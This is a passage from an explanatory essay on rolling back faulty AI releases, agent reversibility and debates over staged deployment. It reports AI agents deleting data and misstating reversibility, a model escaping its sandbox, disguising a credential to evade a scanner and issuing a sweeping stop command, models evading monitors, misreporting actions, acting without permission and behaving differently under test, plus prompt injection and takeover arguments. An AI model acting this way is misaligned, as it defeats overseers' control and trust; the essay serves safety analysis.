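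Replacing the agent with an earlier version would not have restored any records. Lemkin recovered the data because a copy existed that the agent had not destroyed. The agent's false statement shows why operators should not rely on an agent to judge whether its own actions are reversible. Replit later announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which limits in advance the damage an agent can do.

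The deleted records were on systems that Replit controlled. An agent's actions can also reach machines outside its operator's control. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make agents' actions reversible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the idea of sagas. Developers pair each action with one that offsets it, such as "book" with "cancel". The system logs what the agent does and, if the task fails, runs the offsetting actions in reverse order, without asking the language model to work out a repair. The Planarian system, described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), saves copies of local files and records offsetting actions for changes on other computers.

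Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new problems. If the saved state dates from before a payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. It may also regain a permission that has since expired. ACRFence, another system in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, keeps a separate log of irreversible actions that survives the restoration. It can then reuse the recorded result or treat the work as a new branch. However, someone first has to identify which actions are irreversible. None of the systems the paper compares removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached outside services.

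The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that researchers often propose rollback mechanisms for agents but almost never measure how well they work. It recommends measuring how often recovery succeeds, how much information is lost and what resources recovery uses. Two of the available experiments suggest that successful recovery is far from certain.

*Atomix* (2026) tested a system that retries failed tool calls, compensates for reversible actions and removes duplicates. On 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, with a fault rate of 30 percent, the system completed 57 percent of the tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Six alternatives, including one based on sagas, did so on 0 to 7 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for Atomix is wide, about 39 to 73 percent, because there were so few tasks, but its advantage over the alternatives is clear. That advantage was greatest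 when a tool had carried out an action but failed before reporting it.

*UndoBench* (2026) examined this ambiguity with one Gemini model and one GLM model. When the agents retried after an unclear failure, they duplicated an external action in 66 percent of trials with Gemini and 51 percent with GLM. A common safeguard is idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. A payment service can achieve this by storing each request's ID and ignoring a second request with the same ID. With this safeguard, the recovery rate rose from 21 to 33 percent. The confidence interval for the improvement ran from 0.07 to 33 percentage points, before correcting for testing several methods, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

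These experiments test recovery from technical failures in tasks with a known correct result. After a bad release, operators must also find actions that succeeded technically but were wrong. Suppose a faulty version causes 1,000 such actions, operators find 90 percent of them, 80 percent of those have a compensating action, and it works 95 percent of the time. They repair

1,000 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 684,

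and 316 remain, although the rollback of the software itself was completely successful.

### Advice and beliefs

When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, it changed the answers ChatGPT gave from then on. The rollback did not help a user who had already stopped taking medication or sent an angry message on the chatbot's advice. Old conversations can also remain in a user's account, where the user can reread the bad advice.

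A company could compensate by sending a correction, like Garcia-Molina and Salem's second letter. It would first have to find the affected conversations, which raises the same privacy problems as looking for vulnerable users. The correction might also come too late or fail to convince the user. Psychologists have found that people often keep relying on false information after they have read and understood a correction (the continued influence effect). A user who felt flattered by the original answer has even less reason to welcome the correction.

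Companies can therefore do most about such harm before an answer reaches anyone.

### Attachment to a withdrawn model

People can also become attached to a particular model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model choices. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warm manner or described losing a companion. About a day later, Altman announced that paying users could choose the model again, and it returned within days. He later said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on.

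A rollback takes away a version that some users may prefer, especially if its fault was to flatter them. Users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, although it did so to introduce a newer model, not because a release had failed. The protests show that the withdrawal distressed those users, but not how many users it harmed or how seriously.

Bringing GPT-4o back ended the sudden loss but also gave people more time to become attached to it. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but in a service with hundreds of millions of users, that can mean several hundred thousand people. Advance notice and a period when both models are available give users time to adapt, but they cannot replace what some users valued in the old model.

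### When a rollback causes harm

Going back to the old version can do harm by making data unreadable, repeating payments or removing something people depend on. It can also reopen a security hole if the withdrawn version had fixed it. Going back may be impossible, as it was for the machines that CrowdStrike's update left unable to start. If the system has overwritten its last known good version, going back may restore the fault.

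Operators can compare the two options if they can express the harm in the same unit. Let a be the additional harm per hour from keeping the new version, t the number of hours needed to repair it, and R the harm caused by the rollback. Going back is better if

a × t > R.

Suppose the new version causes 50 more failed orders an hour than the old one, and a rollback would make 1,000 orders unreadable. If engineers need four hours for a repair, keeping the new version causes 200 more failed orders and is the better choice. If they need more than 20 hours, rolling back is better. They may be able to avoid both problems by turning off the faulty function with a feature flag. The calculation is much less useful when the choice is between failed orders and something like dangerous medical advice.

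An automatic rollback usually starts without any such comparison. That is reasonable if the team has tested the rollback and R is close to zero, as it is for most changes that only affect how a web page loads. If a release changes stored data or lets an agent act outside the system, the team has to estimate R in advance.

### What operators can reverse, compensate for or only limit

| Effect of the faulty version | What operators can do | What they need, or what remains |
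|---|---|---|
| Wrong program code or model weights | reverse | the complete earlier configuration |
| Data in a new format | reverse | an old version that can read both formats |
| Deleted files or records | reverse | a backup beyond the faulty version's reach; newer changes may be lost |
| Message still in a holding queue | reverse | detection before the holding period ends |
| Wrong booking or payment | compensate | a cancellation or refund; fees and missed opportunities may remain |
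| Email already read | compensate | a correction; the reader may already have acted |
| Program run on other people's machines | compensate in part | the owners' help in finding and removing it |
| Leaked private records | limit beforehand | restricted access; nobody can make recipients forget |
| Harmful advice already followed | limit beforehand | tests and restrictions on sensitive subjects; later help may reduce the damage |
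| Changed beliefs | limit beforehand | tests for sycophancy and false statements; a correction may work only in part |
| Attachment to a model | limit beforehand | less encouragement of dependence; notice can soften a later withdrawal |

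## Arguments over gradual release as a safety strategy for AI

Companies cannot undo some of the harm a model does, so they have to decide before release who gets the model and what it may do. OpenAI has made gradual release a general safety strategy, in which it learns from each model in use before releasing a more capable one. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about whether milder failures would come before a disastrous one, and whether people could still correct the disastrous one.

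### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion, to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the largest in November. Between releases, OpenAI and its research partners studied how people might misuse the model and how to detect text generated by it.

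In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the next larger version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI considered the last increase small, which made it more willing to publish the largest version.

Each step of GPT-2's release reached everyone and was permanent, unlike the stages of a canary release. OpenAI later delayed another model that it planned to let anyone download, warning that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted by AiNews. Delaying GPT-2 also helped only while nobody else had a similar model. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the largest version, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

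### Iterative deployment

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI links its caution over GPT-2 to its earlier expectation that AI would become very powerful in one sudden jump. On that view, a company has to practice by treating weak systems more carefully than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects systems to improve gradually and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

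OpenAI's main argument for gradual release is that testers cannot foresee everything people will do with a model. After the GPT-4o rollback, for example, OpenAI reported that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. OpenAI learned of this gap from real use, but only after the faulty update had reached people seeking such advice.

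OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adapt. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to experience AI's benefits and drawbacks, adjust the economy and make rules. If a company kept its models secret for years and then released a very powerful one, nobody outside would be prepared. Altman acknowledged that releases could also help malicious users and speed up an unsafe race between companies, and that OpenAI might have to change its strategy if these risks outweighed the benefits.

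*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, praises OpenAI's 2025 document but disputes several of its key assumptions. Mowshowitz argues that even if progress is gradual, mistakes may not stay correctable, because a series of small improvements can still produce a model capable of irreversible damage.

Society also has less time to adapt than it had in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over almost nine months. In 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and it lists launches of other new models on 22 September, 29 September and 26 October. That is five launch dates in less than eleven weeks. A harm that takes months to develop, such as emotional dependence, would hardly be visible before the next model arrived.

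### The argument for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also favor learning from use, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations need time to rebuild their work around it. They also expect people to give AI control over important matters only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system that took instructions too literally, for instance, would cause trouble in minor uses first, so nobody would trust it with major ones.

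Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a developer can make a model safe in isolation, because harm depends on context. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling a product or trying to steal a password. Mail filters and browsers have more information about the message and its recipient, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses there. More generally, they recommend resilience, which is society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose policies that keep powerful models in a few hands, partly because many organizations would then depend on the same few systems and share their weaknesses.

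Computer security offers some support for this view. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. But attackers can use a similar model to find the same flaws, and a fix protects only the computers that install it.

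Slow adoption offers less protection when a company updates a service that people already use. ChatGPT took years to gain its users, but OpenAI rolled out the sycophantic GPT-4o update to all of them within two days.

### When correction afterwards is enough

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and care only about its average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A faulty system may then behave badly for a while, but people can correct it before the damage becomes serious. The situation is not low-stakes if AI systems could quickly seize resources or corrupt the training process, because people might then be unable to correct them.

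Operators can apply this idea by estimating the greatest possible loss before a correction takes effect:

n × T × h.

Here n is the number of decisions per hour, T is the number of hours needed to notice and correct a fault, and h is the most damage that one decision can do. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 customer inquiries an hour, a mistake costs at most $5, and a correction takes 24 hours. Even if every decision is wrong, the loss is

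1,000 × 24 × $5 = $120,000.

An agent that can transfer $1 million could lose all of it in a single payment. A canary release with 1 percent of the traffic would reduce the number of payments but not the harm each one could do. If the company instead limits the agent to ten payments an hour of at most $50 each, the most it can lose in 24 hours is $12,000. Limiting permissions can therefore make it acceptable to correct mistakes afterwards when doing so would otherwise be reckless, as long as the agent cannot get around the limits.

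### Harm that comes without a warning

A canary release protects most users by letting a few encounter a fault first. It cannot do this if a single occurrence of the fault is unacceptable. Suppose a model causes a disaster in one of every million uses, without any milder warning sign, and people use it 10 million times a day. On average, the first disaster would come 2.4 hours after a full release, or ten days after a canary release to 1 percent of the traffic. The canary release gives the company more time to find the fault by other means, but its health metrics look normal until the disaster happens.

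Giving a model tools makes irreversible harm more likely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email. A chatbot may respond with misleading text, while an agent may run unauthorized code, leak data or take some other irreversible action.

Some models may also behave differently when they judge they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of GPT-6 Astra's behavior in AISI's tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

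Comparing a new version with the previous one also cannot reveal a fault that both share. If both give dangerous answers in 2 percent of sensitive conversations, the difference between canary and control is zero, and the release passes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents much of its evidence in this relative form. In a set of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in 12, leaving other safeguards to stop them.

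How two models compare also depends on the scenario. In one of OpenAI's tests, models given very hard hacking tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. The order was reversed in AISI's simulations, where Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both organizations tested the models without their usual safeguards, so neither result shows how often users would encounter such behavior.

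### The claim that the decisive case allows no retry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that experience with released models cannot prepare people for the most dangerous one. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has four steps:

1. Engineers can learn from an AI system's failures only while the system is too weak to overpower humanity.
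2. A much more powerful system will have options that no earlier system had, so the good behavior of weaker systems does not show how it will act.
3. If it pursues the wrong goals, people will not be able to stop it and try again.
4. The methods for controlling it therefore have to work the first time, although engineers could test them only on weaker systems.

They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but cannot reach after launch. If they are right, the share of users who receive the system hardly matters, because a single copy could be enough.

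In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Weaker models may deceive their users or evade restrictions in ways similar to stronger models, and researchers can study this behavior while it is still harmless.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable system need not become powerful, because people grant power through access to money, machines and institutions, and can withhold that access. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to get such access without permission.

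The two sides thus disagree about how well experience with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. A staged rollout cannot settle this, because one would expect twenty safe releases both if each model really is safe and if none has yet been capable enough to cause a disaster.

### OpenAI's long-running model

A case from OpenAI provides some evidence for both sides. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first let a limited group inside the company use it under monitoring.

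In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The task's public instructions told participants to post results on GitHub. The sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its work on GitHub as the public instructions said.

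In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behavior. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

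To check these safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught many more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It did not give the number of sessions, which is needed to calculate how rare such events are.

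Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that a small, monitored trial revealed a new problem while the damage was still minor. Critics can point out that earlier models had stayed within the sandbox partly because they gave up too soon, so their record was weak evidence about how the new one would behave. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post from the trial, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. This disclosure was harmless, but the company could not have taken back a dangerous one.

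The new protection relies on monitoring, which has its own weaknesses. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation organizations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

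### Staging by user, permission and capability

A canary release usually starts with a small share of ordinary traffic. In 2026, AI companies increasingly decided who could use a model, what it could access and which of its abilities were available.

In June, the US government influenced OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Altman reportedly told employees that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

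OpenAI staged Astra in a similar way. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the release to strengthen its safeguards. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organizations received Astra first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and developers. Only a small group of testers could initially use its most advanced hacking abilities.

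Such restrictions can be permanent. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes a program in which users who prove their identity get more capable models, and higher levels of verification unlock more powerful features. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers the same model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but only verified organizations and certain business customers can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards against hacking and biological misuse.

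| What the company restricts | Harm it limits | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| share of traffic | number of people affected by a fault | rare harm, and effects that appear only at full scale |
| users, by trust | misuse by strangers | what malicious users would do |
| permissions, such as internet access | damage from a single action | how the model would use the missing permission |
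| capabilities, through safeguards | dangerous uses by the public | what people would do without the safeguards |

Like volunteer testers, trusted users do not represent the public. A security firm that passes a background check is much less likely to attack anyone, so a harmless trial in such a group is weak evidence that a public release would be safe. Limiting access to trusted users can still help because it keeps the model from most attackers and gives defenders time to repair flaws.

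### Many small decisions in place of one

A staged rollout replaces the single decision to give everyone a new version with a series of smaller decisions about whether there is a reason to stop before the next increase. Each decision puts fewer people at risk and can draw on evidence from the previous stage. But if the rollout continues unless an alarm stops it, the version may reach everyone without anyone having decided that the evidence justifies a full release.

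More stages help only if they provide new information. Suppose each of five checks catches half of all bad releases. If the checks miss faults independently, only

0.5⁵ = 3 percent

of bad releases pass all five. But if half of the faults show up in the health metric and the other half never do, each check still catches half of the bad releases, while all five together catch no more than the first. Sycophancy that users like, for example, would pass five satisfaction surveys as easily as one.

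Releasing in small steps can also change what each new version is compared with. OpenAI compared the largest version of GPT-2 with the one it had already published and found only a small increase in credibility. A comparison with the smallest version would have addressed how much the whole series of releases had added to the danger. The remedy is to limit the total change, as with small quality losses over many releases.

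In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra instead of testing the model on a small share of customers. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was more persistent than its predecessor but sometimes used outside tools without asking, even when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it did not always report accurately what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after the cancellation.

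A decision about the public launch can still come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, during an evaluation that involved no customers, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since tightened security in training as well. It resumed work on its most capable models on 1 October with their internet access cut off. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, unnamed sources describe a debate inside both companies about reserving future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

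The number of outside users is therefore a poor way to define a release. A company would do better to require a person to explicitly approve every step whose effects a rollback could not undo. These steps include removing a safeguard, publishing weights and first giving an agent access to outside systems, even in a test. An automatic system can reasonably handle an increase from 5 to 10 percent of traffic if the use is low-stakes in Christiano's sense.
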